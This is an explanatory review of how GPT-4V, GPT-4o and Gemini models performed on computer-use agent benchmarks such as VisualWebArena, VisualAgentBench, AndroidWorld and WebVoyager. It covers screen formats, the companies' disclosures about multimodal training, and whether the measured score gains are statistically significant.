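# From GPT-4V to natively multimodal models: progress on agent benchmarks

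## What agent benchmarks measure and what "natively multimodal" means

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step, it receives the current state of a website, desktop or phone and chooses an action, such as a click or a line of typing, until it stops. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents, each with an automatic check of the end result. The main score is the success rate, the share of tasks that pass this check. These tests changed in autumn 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of its GPT-4 language model that could read images. Most software is designed for people to look at, and researchers could now give a leading model the screen itself instead of only a text description.

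OpenAI released GPT-4o and Google released Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Both are usually called "natively multimodal", which means that the developer trained the model on text and images (and often audio) together from the start. Judging whether such models operated computers better than GPT-4V requires knowing what a success rate measures and how much the two companies disclosed about their training.

### The loop and the final check

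*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 910 tasks across three self-hosted websites: a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. One task is to buy the least expensive red blanket in the shop's "Blankets & Throws" category. The agent program (the software around the model) sends the model this instruction and the current page. The model replies with one action from a short list: click an element, type into it, scroll, go back, open an address or stop. The program carries out the action in the browser and sends back the new page. An agent might open the category, sort it by price, scroll past the grey blankets, open a red one and check out. After the last action, a script opens the page of the most recent order and looks for the right product code and the word "Red". The task scores 1 if the script finds both and 0 otherwise.

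This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The website is in some state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o* that reveals only part of that state (one page, not the shop's whole stock) and chooses an action *a*. A transition function turns *s* and *a* into the next state, and a reward function gives the score at the end. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme for 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The loop ends when the model declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches the step limit of 15 actions per task. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, a script reads the browser's cookie data after the agent has finished and checks whether the cookies are gone.

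Answering a question about a picture avoids some of the difficulties an agent faces. Somebody has already chosen the picture, the answer is usually in it, and a wrong reply doesn't affect what comes next. An agent has to reach the right page before it can read it, and its mistakes change what it sees next. If an agent picked the right action 95 percent of the time and could never recover from an error, it would finish a ten-step task about 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would finish only about 35 percent of the time. These figures are a rough guide because real agents can sometimes backtrack, but Koh and colleagues also treat longer tasks as harder, classifying those that take up to three actions as easy and those that take ten or more as hard. Results on pictures can therefore be a poor guide to results on computers. Xie and colleagues were surprised to find that Anthropic's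 Claude 3 Opus, which was reputed to match GPT-4V on common benchmarks, did far worse than GPT-4V on their desktop tasks.

Checking the end state also lets an agent complete a task in its own way. An older method replays saved web pages and compares each of the agent's steps with what a person did there. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested agents on both saved pages and live websites. The results differed because several plans can complete the same task and the recording contains only one. They considered the live test the better indicator of performance.

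VisualWebArena's final check gives no credit for partial success, whereas OSWorld's can award a fraction of a point. One of the students Koh and colleagues recruited as a human baseline failed a VisualWebArena task by putting an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list. Some VisualWebArena checks also rely on other AI models. GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a free-text answer means the same as the reference answer, and a small vision model answers questions such as whether the shirt on the wish list is green. Errors by these models affect the success rate.

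Both benchmarks also include impossible tasks, to test whether an agent recognises that they can't be done. VisualWebArena has 46, and the agent must give a reason, which a model grades. OSWorld has 30, and the agent only has to declare failure. An agent that gave up immediately on every OSWorld task would therefore score about 8 percent, which matters when comparing the low scores of 2024.

### Grounding and the four screen formats

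Grounding turns an intended action ("press Save") into the right element or screen position. An agent can make the right plan and still click on the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues describe a browser action as a triplet (*e*, *o*, *v*), where *e* is the element, *o* the operation, such as a click, and *v* any value to enter, such as a date. Models generally do not produce the triplet directly. When asked to rent the cheapest truck on a car rental site, GPT-4V writes a sentence about clicking the "Find Your Truck" button, and the agent program must then find that button among several hundred elements on the page. Finding the element is harder than extracting the operation and the value from the sentence, which is fairly easy.

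To measure how much this mattered, Zheng and colleagues had people do the grounding by hand. With that help, GPT-4V completed 51.1 percent of tasks on live websites. The gap between the best automatic method and human grounding was 20 to 30 percent. Many of the failures of early agents therefore came after the model had chosen a sensible action.

How difficult grounding is depends heavily on how the agent program presents the screen. Benchmarks use four formats.

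The first is the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen, made for assistive software such as screen readers. A model that cannot read images can still use it. On a desktop the raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), so Xie and colleagues filtered it down to a table of each element's type, name, text, position and size. The model can copy an element's coordinates from this table instead of working out where the element is. Some software doesn't supply a tree, and the text may omit visual details such as the colour of a blanket. To provide such details, Koh and colleagues also tested agents on trees to which a separate captioning model had added descriptions of the pictures.

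A plain screenshot is closest to what a person sees. In OSWorld it is a 1920 by 1080 pixel image, and the model has to answer with exact coordinates, such as a right-click at (300, 540). This is the hardest format for grounding, but also the most general, because it needs no special support from the software on the screen. It can also be far more compact. Zheng and colleagues describe a web page whose underlying code would take 186,490 tokens to read, while GPT-4V could process the screenshot in 1,445.

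The third format combines the screenshot with the accessibility tree, so the model has both an image of the page and a list of its elements.

The fourth is set-of-marks, a screenshot on which every clickable element has a numbered box, so that the model can name a number instead of a position. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) devised it for ordinary photographs in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, because GPT-4V could hardly give accurate coordinates even for a dog in a picture. They used image segmentation software to divide the photograph into regions and put a mark on each. Marking a computer screen is easier because the agent program can take the outlines of the elements from the page's code or from the accessibility tree.

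The evidence on whether marks help is mixed. Koh and colleagues found a modest benefit for GPT-4V on web pages, but Zheng and colleagues found that it often described the right element and then picked the wrong number. Different set-ups may explain this. Koh and colleagues gave the model a text list of the numbered elements along with the picture and let it act on the numbers directly, while Zheng and colleagues had it describe the action first and then match the description to a box. On the desktop, Xie and colleagues saw GPT-4V do slightly worse with marks than with a screenshot and tree. They suspected that in a spreadsheet, where every cell gets a box, the marks add more clutter than useful information.

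These formats test image reading to different degrees. In VisualWebArena, the model refers to elements by number, never by coordinates. Koh and colleagues chose this to focus on high-level reasoning, because many models had not been trained to point at small targets. Their GPT-4V agents also received the machine-written picture captions. Much better vision would therefore raise a model's score less there than on OSWorld's plain screenshots, and comparing two models means little unless both saw the screen in the same format.

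### Joint training and added encoders

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes with these lists. Developers can add the ability to read images after the model is trained. They attach an image encoder, a separate network that converts a picture into lists of numbers, and then train the connection until the language model can use those lists much as it uses words. Koh and colleagues trace this approach to Frozen, a 2021 system that used an encoder tuned to map images into a language model's embedding space. Flamingo, a 2022 system, added layers that let the language model use information from the image. In joint training, by contrast, the training data includes both images and text from the beginning, and one network learns to predict from the mixture.

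Google has made the most explicit case for the second approach. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the standard method had been to train separate components and stitch them together. They said the resulting models could describe images but struggled with more conceptual and complex reasoning. They called Gemini "natively multimodal, pre-trained from the start on different modalities". A modality is a type of data, such as text, image or sound.

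The contrast is less stark in Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which describes the models' visual encoding as inspired by Flamingo and two other earlier systems, "with the important distinction that the models are multimodal from the beginning". For sound, Gemini takes in features from the Universal Speech Model, a separate Google system. So a natively multimodal model may still contain or depend on encoders, because the term refers to when the different kinds of data came together in training.

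### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI's documents do not establish that GPT-4V was a text model with an encoder added later, or that the 2024 models replaced such a design. GPT-4 could already take images as input when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) in March of that year, but the report omits details of the architecture, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The vision feature reached the wider public that autumn, with OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated 25 September. According to the system card, OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, by the same process as GPT-4, and first trained the model to predict the next word using "a large dataset of text and image data". That description fits both a model trained on images from the start and one trained on text first and images later.

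GPT-4V took images directly, with no other model translating them into text first. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), an early exploration of the model by Microsoft researchers, lists inputs including text alone, a single image with text, and several images interleaved with text.

The name "GPT-4V" is used loosely. When Yang and colleagues tested set-of-marks in October 2023, OpenAI did not yet offer the model through an API, the interface by which other programs call a model, so they had to submit their pictures through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI introduced the first API version, gpt-4-vision-preview, as GPT-4 Turbo with vision at a developer conference that Microsoft dates to 6 November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, so it is very unlikely to be the same model that finished training in 2022. Koh and colleagues ran this preview under the name GPT-4V, so the little that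 OpenAI disclosed about training on images strictly concerns a predecessor of the model they tested. OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo with vision generally available in the API on 9 April 2024.

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 (*Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model*, 2023) and opened the mid-sized version, Gemini Pro, to developers a week later. Google disclosed more than OpenAI had, stating that it trained the models jointly on text, images, audio and video, with data that included web documents, books and code. It also reported changing the mixture during training, giving more weight to domain-relevant data towards the end. Its account of the training data omitted the share of images and the point at which they were introduced.

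Gemini 1.5 Pro followed on 15 February 2024, when Google (2024) invited developers to sign up for a private preview. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis described it as a mid-size multimodal model whose main novelties were a mixture-of-experts design, in which each input activates only some parts of the network, and the ability to take up to a million tokens of input. They did not mention joint training again, so the case for calling Gemini 1.5 native depends on what Google had written about the Gemini family two months earlier. Google introduced a lighter model, 1.5 Flash, at its 2024 I/O conference, and by then both models were in public preview, according to its *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*.

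OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API on 13 May 2024. In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI says it trained one model "end-to-end" on text, images and sound, so that the same neural network handles every input and output. This describes the finished network more than the order of training, and the announcement never uses the phrase "natively multimodal". VentureBeat uses that phrase as its own description in *What OpenAI's new GPT-4o model means for developers*. OpenAI repeats the end-to-end claim in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, and adds that the pre-training data for text and voice ran up to October 2023.

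The launch announcement contrasted GPT-4o with the chain of separate models behind Voice Mode, the feature for speaking with ChatGPT. One model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The chain lost tone of voice and background noise, and with GPT-4 the answer took 5.4 seconds on average. GPT-4V did not work this way, and an agent that received a screenshot and returned a line of text never used the chain. GPT-4o's handling of sound didn't affect such an agent either, because OpenAI first offered the model to developers for text and images only.

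In May 2024, GPT-4o gave agent developers a newer model that was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at half the price. OpenAI reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on text, reasoning and code, and beat it on vision. If weak image reading was limiting GPT-4V's performance as an agent, GPT-4o should have scored higher, especially when the agent had only a screenshot to work from.

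## VisualWebArena: from 16.4 to 19.8 percent

Koh and colleagues ran GPT-4V and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena with the same agent program, so the two models' scores are directly comparable. GPT-4V completed 16.37 percent of the 910 tasks and GPT-4o completed 19.78 percent, while people completed 88.7 percent of a sample of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 31 more tasks than GPT-4V, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Google's models improved more, from 5.71 percent for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 11.98 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

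### The sites, the tasks and the human score

Koh and colleagues filled their three websites with real material. The classifieds site has 65,955 listings, which they copied from Craigslist over three weeks, replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones. The forum, a stand-in for Reddit, has 31,464 posts with pictures ranging from memes to charts. The shop sells products copied from Amazon. Because the researchers host the sites themselves and can reset them, GPT-4o saw the same listings and prices as GPT-4V had months earlier.

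Six graduate students wrote the tasks from 314 templates, filling in the blanks to make an average of 2.9 tasks from each. For instance, a template with blanks for an attribute, an item and a price range became a request for the cheapest red Toyota between $3,000 and $6,000. All the tasks require looking at the page, and about a quarter also include a picture in the instruction. One task is to find the forum for the city whose skyline appears in a photograph. GPT-4V recognised Pittsburgh from the logos on two buildings. Another agent, given only the machine-written caption "city skyline with many tall buildings", couldn't identify the city.

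In one task on the classifieds site, the agent must find the user's own listing of a white car, change the price to $25,000 and correct the price in the description. The agent receives a set-of-marks screenshot and the matching text list of elements. Its prompt also contains three worked examples and a request to reason step by step before choosing a single action. The agent has to open the user's listings, pick out the white car, click "Edit item", delete the old price, type the new one, change the description and save. A script then searches the text of the listing, and the agent passes if it contains either "$25000" or "$25,000".

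VisualWebArena has a check for every task, built from a few standard functions. Some test whether the answer matches a text exactly, contains certain words or leaves certain words out. Another measures how alike two images are, using the structural similarity index. When a task is to post several photographs in the most suitable forums, the script calculates this index and accepts a post if it is above a set threshold.

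D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reviewed ten benchmarks for agents that operate software. They gave VisualWebArena full marks for realism, isolation from the live internet and checking the site's actual state, but none for integrity checks, because it has no automatic way to confirm that every task is feasible and isn't already complete at the start. A faulty task would lower every model's score, so such faults matter less for comparing two models than for judging how far either is from perfect.

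The human score comes from seven college students, who completed 204 of the 230 tasks they tried. Some had helped to write the benchmark, but nobody received a task they had written. Many of their failures came from impatience. They gave up on finding a particular post after five or ten minutes and assumed it didn't exist, or bought a cheap product without checking every page for a cheaper one. Koh and colleagues expect that strong agents could avoid such mistakes and might eventually beat people on these tasks.

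### How GPT-4V failed

GPT-4V's score fell as tasks got longer, from 25.8 percent on tasks that take a person up to three actions to 12.9 percent on those that take four to nine and 10.5 percent on those that take ten or more. Its score also fell as the pictures became harder to interpret, from 21.4 percent on tasks that required only recognising colours, shapes or obvious objects to 12.4 percent on those that involved several images, small text or fine detail. GPT-4V seems to have been particularly weak at reading text in images, completing 13.4 percent of the tasks that required it and 16.9 percent of the rest. Its score on tasks that required finding an exact copy of a given picture was slightly above its average.

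Koh and colleagues also read the agents' records and described their failures, but didn't count how often each kind occurred. The agents frequently gave up early. In one task, GPT-4V had to order a six-pack of green chocolate bars and then leave a review whose star rating depended on the shipping cost. It planned the steps correctly and found the right product, but quit instead of scrolling down to the "add to cart" button, which was just below the visible part of the page. Agents also tended to stop when their first search found no match, without trying other words.

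In some runs, the agent got stuck repeating actions. When GPT-4V had to compare two makeup palettes in two browser tabs, it spent most of its time switching between them. The agent program's design may have contributed, because the prompt at each step included the current page and the agent's most recent action but no earlier actions. Koh and colleagues suggest that a fuller record of past pages and actions would reduce this repetition.

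In other cases the agent did the right thing and then abandoned or reversed it. GPT-4V had to buy the banana-themed item from a page of products. It put the correct item in the cart and started to check out, then stopped because it decided the item didn't fit the description. A version of GPT-4 that worked from captions added the right poster to a wish list, then removed it because the text on the wish list page didn't mention waves.

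The agent made several errors in a task that required adding South Korea's country code to the phone number in the user's profile. It opened a blank tab that it never used. Later it typed the corrected number into the box without deleting the old one, which produced a wrong number. It detected the problem but tried again in the same way, making the number longer, until it ran out of steps. The same error would also make the price of the white car wrong.

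Better image understanding would have prevented only some of these failures. In one task, GPT-4V had to find the red product in the second row of a page. It clicked on a blue tablecloth in the first row, looked for an option to order it in red and gave up when there wasn't one. This was partly a misreading of the screen, which a model that reads images better might avoid. Quitting before scrolling and retyping a number without clearing the box are mostly failures of planning and persistence. A new model could raise its score by improving in either area, and the success rate alone doesn't show which one improved.

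### The rerun with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5

Koh and colleagues tested the 2024 models after the conference submission deadline for their benchmark paper and added the results in an appendix. They used the set-of-marks agent for GPT-4o and for preview versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They noted that these models are natively multimodal, "which may allow them to achieve stronger performance on multimodal tasks." The rerun doesn't show whether joint training helped, because the models also differed in other ways. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google also described as natively multimodal, scored about a third as much as GPT-4V.

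The appendix gives percentages for each site, which can be converted back into task counts. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks if Classifieds has 234 tasks, Reddit 210 and Shopping 466. Those totals fit the benchmark's published breakdown, which puts 25.5 percent of tasks on Classifieds, 18.7 percent on Reddit, 50.9 percent on Shopping and the remaining 4.9 percent, about 45 tasks, on more than one site. About 40 of those 45 must count towards Reddit in the results.

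| Model | Classifieds (234) | Reddit (210) | Shopping (466) | All tasks (910) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 23 | 36 | 90 | 149 | 16.37% |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 35 | 97 | 180 | 19.78% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 8 | 8 | 36 | 52 | 5.71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 | 27 | 68 | 109 | 11.98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 10 | 41 | 60 | 6.59% |

GPT-4o completed about a fifth more tasks than GPT-4V, but it closed only about a twentieth of the gap to the human score. Most of the improvement came from Classifieds, where GPT-4o solved 25 more tasks than GPT-4V. It solved seven more on Shopping and one fewer on Reddit.

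Gemini 1.5 Pro completed more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, but 40 fewer than GPT-4V, the older OpenAI model. The lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash did only slightly better than Gemini 1.0 Pro.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o with the same set-of-marks agent but stopped it after five actions instead of 30. The agent completed 172 tasks, or 18.9 percent, only eight fewer than before. GPT-4o therefore seems to have finished most of the tasks it could do within a few steps and gained little from continuing. Changing the agent program raised the score more than the 25 extra actions did. GPT-4o reached 26.4 percent when it could explore several paths and backtrack. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) lists a later agent built on GPT-5 at 52.9 percent.

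### Whether 31 tasks could be chance

Any set of 910 tasks is a sample of the things people might ask a web agent to do. With a different sample, GPT-4V might have scored a little higher and GPT-4o a little lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the size of this effect. For a model that passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is

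SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is 1.2 percentage points for GPT-4V's score and 1.3 for GPT-4o's. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.8 points. Dividing the observed difference of 3.4 points by 1.8 gives a *z*-score of about 1.9.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about 5 percent of the time. They would produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-4V and GPT-4o about 6 percent of the time, so the result just misses the threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.9 points, so the true gain could be zero or twice what Koh and colleagues measured.

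The improvement from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro is much clearer. The difference is 6.3 points, with a *z*-score of about 4.7 and a confidence interval of 3.7 to 8.9 points. The difference between Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash has a *z*-score of only 0.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

These calculations wrongly assume that the tasks are independent. An agent that can find the cheapest red Toyota can probably also find the cheapest blue Honda, so several tasks from one template provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. D'Oro and colleagues make a related point about tasks in the same app, which share menus and navigation.

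The published scores don't show how strongly results within a template are correlated, but the extreme case gives a rough limit on the effect. If all the tasks from a template always passed or failed together, VisualWebArena would contain only 314 independent observations. The standard error of the difference between GPT-4V and GPT-4o would rise from 1.8 to about 3.1 points, and *z* would fall to 1.1. For the two Gemini Pro models, *z* would be 2.8, still above the threshold. The number of templates is slightly uncertain. Koh and colleagues say in their code repository that people tried 233 tasks, "one from each template type", which matches neither the paper's 314 templates nor its 230 human-tested tasks. With 233 groups, the extreme case would give a *z* of 1.0 for OpenAI's models and 2.4 for Google's.

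Comparing the models task by task would probably strengthen the case for GPT-4o. The simple test treats the two scores as if each model had received its own random set of tasks, when in fact both attempted the same ones. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, and a paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the tasks on which they differ. Suppose that GPT-4V and GPT-4o both solved the same 97 tasks. GPT-4V would then have solved 52 that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o 83 that GPT-4V failed. The *z*-score would be

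(83 − 52) / √(83 + 52) ≈ 2.7,

which is comfortably significant. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 30 tasks, and the same formula would give the original 1.9.

The figure of 97 is hypothetical and is based on a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the value Miller uses in a worked example. Finding the real overlap would require matching the two models' results on each task. Koh and colleagues released GPT-4V's step-by-step records for all 910 tasks in March 2024, but for GPT-4o the appendix gives only the rates for each site. If the tasks were independent, even a correlation of 0.1 would bring *z* above 1.96. With a correlation of 0.5 and the extreme assumption about templates, *z* would be about 1.6. GPT-4o was therefore probably the better agent on these tasks, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that.

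The models' own randomness also affects the scores. Koh and colleagues ran the GPT-4 models at a temperature of 1.0, so a model could choose different actions when it saw the same page twice. Running every task several times and averaging the results would reduce this source of error. In an example where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, Miller calculates that running each task twice instead of once would cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times would cut it by half. But more runs can't make up for a small or repetitive set of tasks.

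The Classifieds result looks much stronger than the overall one. GPT-4o solved 48 Classifieds tasks and GPT-4V solved 23, and the simple test gives a *z*-score of about 3.3. But nobody had predicted a gain on that site in particular, and the largest of three differences will usually overstate the real one. Even after allowing for three comparisons, chance alone would produce such a gap only about 1 time in 300, if the tasks are independent. If tasks from the same template pass or fail together, *z* drops to about 1.9. GPT-4V also did unusually badly on Classifieds compared with the other two sites, so part of GPT-4o's lead there may reflect bad luck for GPT-4V.

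Better vision could explain the gain on Classifieds, where pages are crowded with small photographs, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4V on the Reddit pages, which Koh and colleagues describe in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved mostly on the other sites. It completed 57 more tasks than Gemini 1.0 Pro, with only six of the additional tasks on Classifieds, 19 on Reddit and 32 on Shopping.

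## VisualAgentBench and other tests on web, phone and Windows tasks

Several other research groups ran GPT-4V and GPT-4o under the same conditions, and their results differ on which was the better agent. GPT-4o scored 4.5 percentage points higher on VisualAgentBench, which combines five kinds of tasks. The two models scored about the same on live websites, and GPT-4o usually did worse on Windows. VisualAgentBench is the only benchmark here with results for both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer model scored about three times as high.

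### Five environments, one way of prompting

*VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine proprietary models on 746 tasks. Of these, 181 take place in a simulated household, 116 in the game Minecraft, 119 on an Android phone and 165 on websites. In the remaining 165, the agent repairs the styling of a web page.

The household and Minecraft tasks leave out most of the fine control that a robot or a human player would need, because Liu and colleagues wanted to test high-level decisions, which they considered the strength of large models. In one household task, the agent has to put a banana and an apple into a compost bin using ready-made actions such as "grasp" and "put inside". If it tries to grasp the banana from across the room, the simulator reports that the banana is too far away, and the agent has to move to the countertop first. In a typical Minecraft task, obtaining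 a fishing rod, the agent can call scripts for crafting and smelting or pass an instruction to Steve-1, a separate model that controls the character.

On phones and websites, the agent sees a set-of-marks screenshot. The website tasks come from WebArena, an older benchmark for agents that read text. Liu and colleagues selected 165 of its 812 tasks and fixed those with implausible conditions.

Each style repair task starts with a web page that has one damaged rule in its CSS, the code that sets its layout and appearance. The benchmark includes only changes that make the page look clearly different. The agent compares the damaged page with a picture of the intended design, edits the code and checks the result, for up to ten rounds. It also gets a written hint describing the difference between the two pictures.

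Every proprietary model got the same kind of prompt, with a description of the task, a list of actions and some worked examples. To save money, Liu and colleagues usually sent only the latest image, with the text of earlier steps. For style repair, which depends on comparing images, they sent the earlier images too.

GPT-4o came first with an average of 36.2 percent, followed by GPT-4V with 31.7 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo with 29.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 26.9 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 19.8 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 6.3. Each environment counts equally in these averages, regardless of how many tasks it has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in Minecraft, 56.0 percent, but completed only 7.2 percent of the website tasks.

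### Where GPT-4o gained on GPT-4V

The published percentages correspond to 264 completed tasks for GPT-4o and 232 for GPT-4V. GPT-4o completed nine more household tasks, nine more in Minecraft (55.2 percent, up from 47.4) and nine more in style repair (34.5 percent, up from 29.1). It completed six more on Android (31.9 percent, up from 26.9) and one fewer on websites (18.2 percent, down from 18.8). Of the 284 phone and website tasks, GPT-4o completed 68 and GPT-4V completed 63, so most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the other three kinds of task.

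The simple test that gave a *z*-score of 1.9 for the gain on VisualWebArena gives about 1.8 here, also just short of the usual significance threshold. None of the five environments shows a significant difference in the main test.

Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 139 tasks and Gemini 1.0 Pro only 42, a difference far too large to be chance. But this improvement too came mostly from the household tasks, Minecraft and style repair, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro hadn't fixed a single page. On the phone and website tasks together, the total rose from 21 to 33.

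The website tasks may not distinguish well between OpenAI's models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, completed 20.6 percent of them, more than either GPT-4o or GPT-4V, although it averaged only 20.5 percent across the five environments.

GPT-4o was also much less likely to recover from mistakes on phones and websites. In the conference version of *VisualAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that when a run included an incorrect action, GPT-4o still succeeded 46.4 percent of the time in Minecraft and 32.5 percent in the household environment, but only 4.3 percent on websites and 3.6 percent on the phone. They attribute this to actions in apps and websites that the agent often can't undo.

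The clearest evidence that GPT-4o read images better than GPT-4V comes from a variation on style repair. When Liu and colleagues removed the written hint, GPT-4V's score fell from 29.1 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.5 to 24.2 percent. Without the hint, GPT-4o completed 40 tasks and GPT-4V completed 4, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. GPT-4V could repair a page when told what was wrong, but it could rarely find the fault by comparing two pictures, which GPT-4o could often do. With the hint, the gap was only nine tasks. Other benchmarks that supply text alongside the image may understate improvements in vision in the same way.

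The comparison also depends on the prompt. When GPT-4o no longer had to write down its reasoning before each action, its score fell from 55.2 to 48.3 percent in Minecraft, barely above GPT-4V's 47.4, but rose from 34.5 to 38.2 percent in style repair. Liu and colleagues tested this change on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not on GPT-4V, so it isn't clear how the two OpenAI models would compare without written reasoning.

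### Phones: text was often enough

VisualAgentBench numbers the elements on a phone screen because the models of 2024 were bad at locating them. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares models on 1,272 short instructions, such as "close", each with a screenshot on which the model has to locate the right element. GPT-4 located 16.2 percent of the elements and GPT-4o 18.3 percent. UGround, a much smaller model that Gou and colleagues trained for this purpose, located 73.3 percent.

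GPT-4o's lead was somewhat larger when the models only described the element in words and UGround located it. UGround found 81.4 percent of the elements from GPT-4o's descriptions, compared with 75.6 percent from GPT-4's. GPT-4o was thus a little better than GPT-4 at identifying what to click, but almost as bad at locating it. These tests measured single steps, not how many whole tasks either model could complete.

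On phones, a good text description could replace the screenshot. *AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expanded VisualAgentBench's phone tasks into a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps, such as maps, music and system settings. All the apps work offline, and the phone's clock and location are the same in every run. One agent received a screenshot with numbered elements, and another received only a compressed text list of the same elements. GPT-4o with the screenshots and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with the text each completed 43 tasks (31.16 percent). The model and the input both differ, but the older model did as well as GPT-4o without seeing the screen, so these tasks seem to have required little vision.

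*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a larger project from Google, has no like-for-like pair of models. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2, a smaller Google model whose weights anyone can download, but not GPT-4V, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.0.

The benchmark has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated Pixel 6 phone. One task is to send a text message to a given number. At the start of each run, the software generates a new number and message, and at the end it checks the phone's message database to see whether the agent sent the right text. An agent can usually take up to twice as many steps as a person needed. People completed 80 percent of the tasks.

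The best agent, GPT-4 Turbo with a text list from the accessibility tree, completed 30.6 percent of the tasks. When Rawles and colleagues added screenshots with numbered elements, its score fell to 25.4 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 19.4 to 22.8 percent. These changes amount to about six tasks for GPT-4 Turbo and four for Gemini, so they are weak evidence that one model used images better than the other. A simpler prompt, without the guidelines and the step in which the agent reviews its last action, had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4 Turbo's text-only score to 19.8 percent.

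Rawles and colleagues also measured how much the score varied when only the randomly generated details changed. In three runs of the full benchmark, the GPT-4 Turbo agent scored 27.6, 26.3 and 33.2 percent. The score of the same model in the same agent program can therefore vary by almost seven points, more than GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4V on VisualAgentBench's phone tasks. Some tasks that the agent always failed with one set of details were fairly easy for it with another. Rawles and colleagues recommend averaging over several sets, but even that doesn't cover everything that varies between real phones. D'Oro and colleagues point out that AndroidWorld changes names, numbers and dates, but doesn't change the look of the apps or systematically vary the data already in them.

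### Websites: no clear gain

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison on live websites. It is both an agent program and a set of 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. He, Yao and colleagues published results for GPT-4V in January 2024 and added GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in a later version. The agent receives a screenshot with numbered elements, plus the text and type of each element. It can take up to 15 steps and keeps its three most recent views of the page. For GPT-4V, He and colleagues used gpt-4-vision-preview, the November 2023 preview that Koh and colleagues had also tested.

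Fixed answers are impractical for most of these tasks, because flight prices change and some questions are open-ended. He and colleagues therefore gave an AI model the task, the agent's answer and all the screenshots from the run, and asked it to decide whether the agent had succeeded. They repeated this with three different judges:

- With GPT-4V as the judge, GPT-4V scored 57.1 percent and GPT-4o 55.5 percent.
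- With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4V scored 63.0 percent and GPT-4o 64.1 percent.
- With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, GPT-4V scored 55.1 percent and GPT-4o 54.9 percent.

Each OpenAI model came out slightly ahead when it was the judge. Claude favored its own runs much more strongly, giving itself 61.6 percent, but rated the two OpenAI models almost equal. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with the human verdict only 85.3 percent of the time, so gaps of one or two points mean very little.

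When GPT-4V judges the results, nearly all of its lead over GPT-4o comes from one website, Google Flights. GPT-4V completed 51.6 percent of about 40 tasks there and GPT-4o only 28.6 percent, a gap of about ten tasks, which is also the gap on the whole benchmark. GPT-4o repeatedly failed to select "one way" for one-way trips, treating a departure date alone as enough. He and colleagues thought a different prompt might help. GPT-4o's gains and losses on the other sites roughly cancelled out. For instance, it did better than GPT-4V on Booking and the Cambridge Dictionary but worse on Google Search and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

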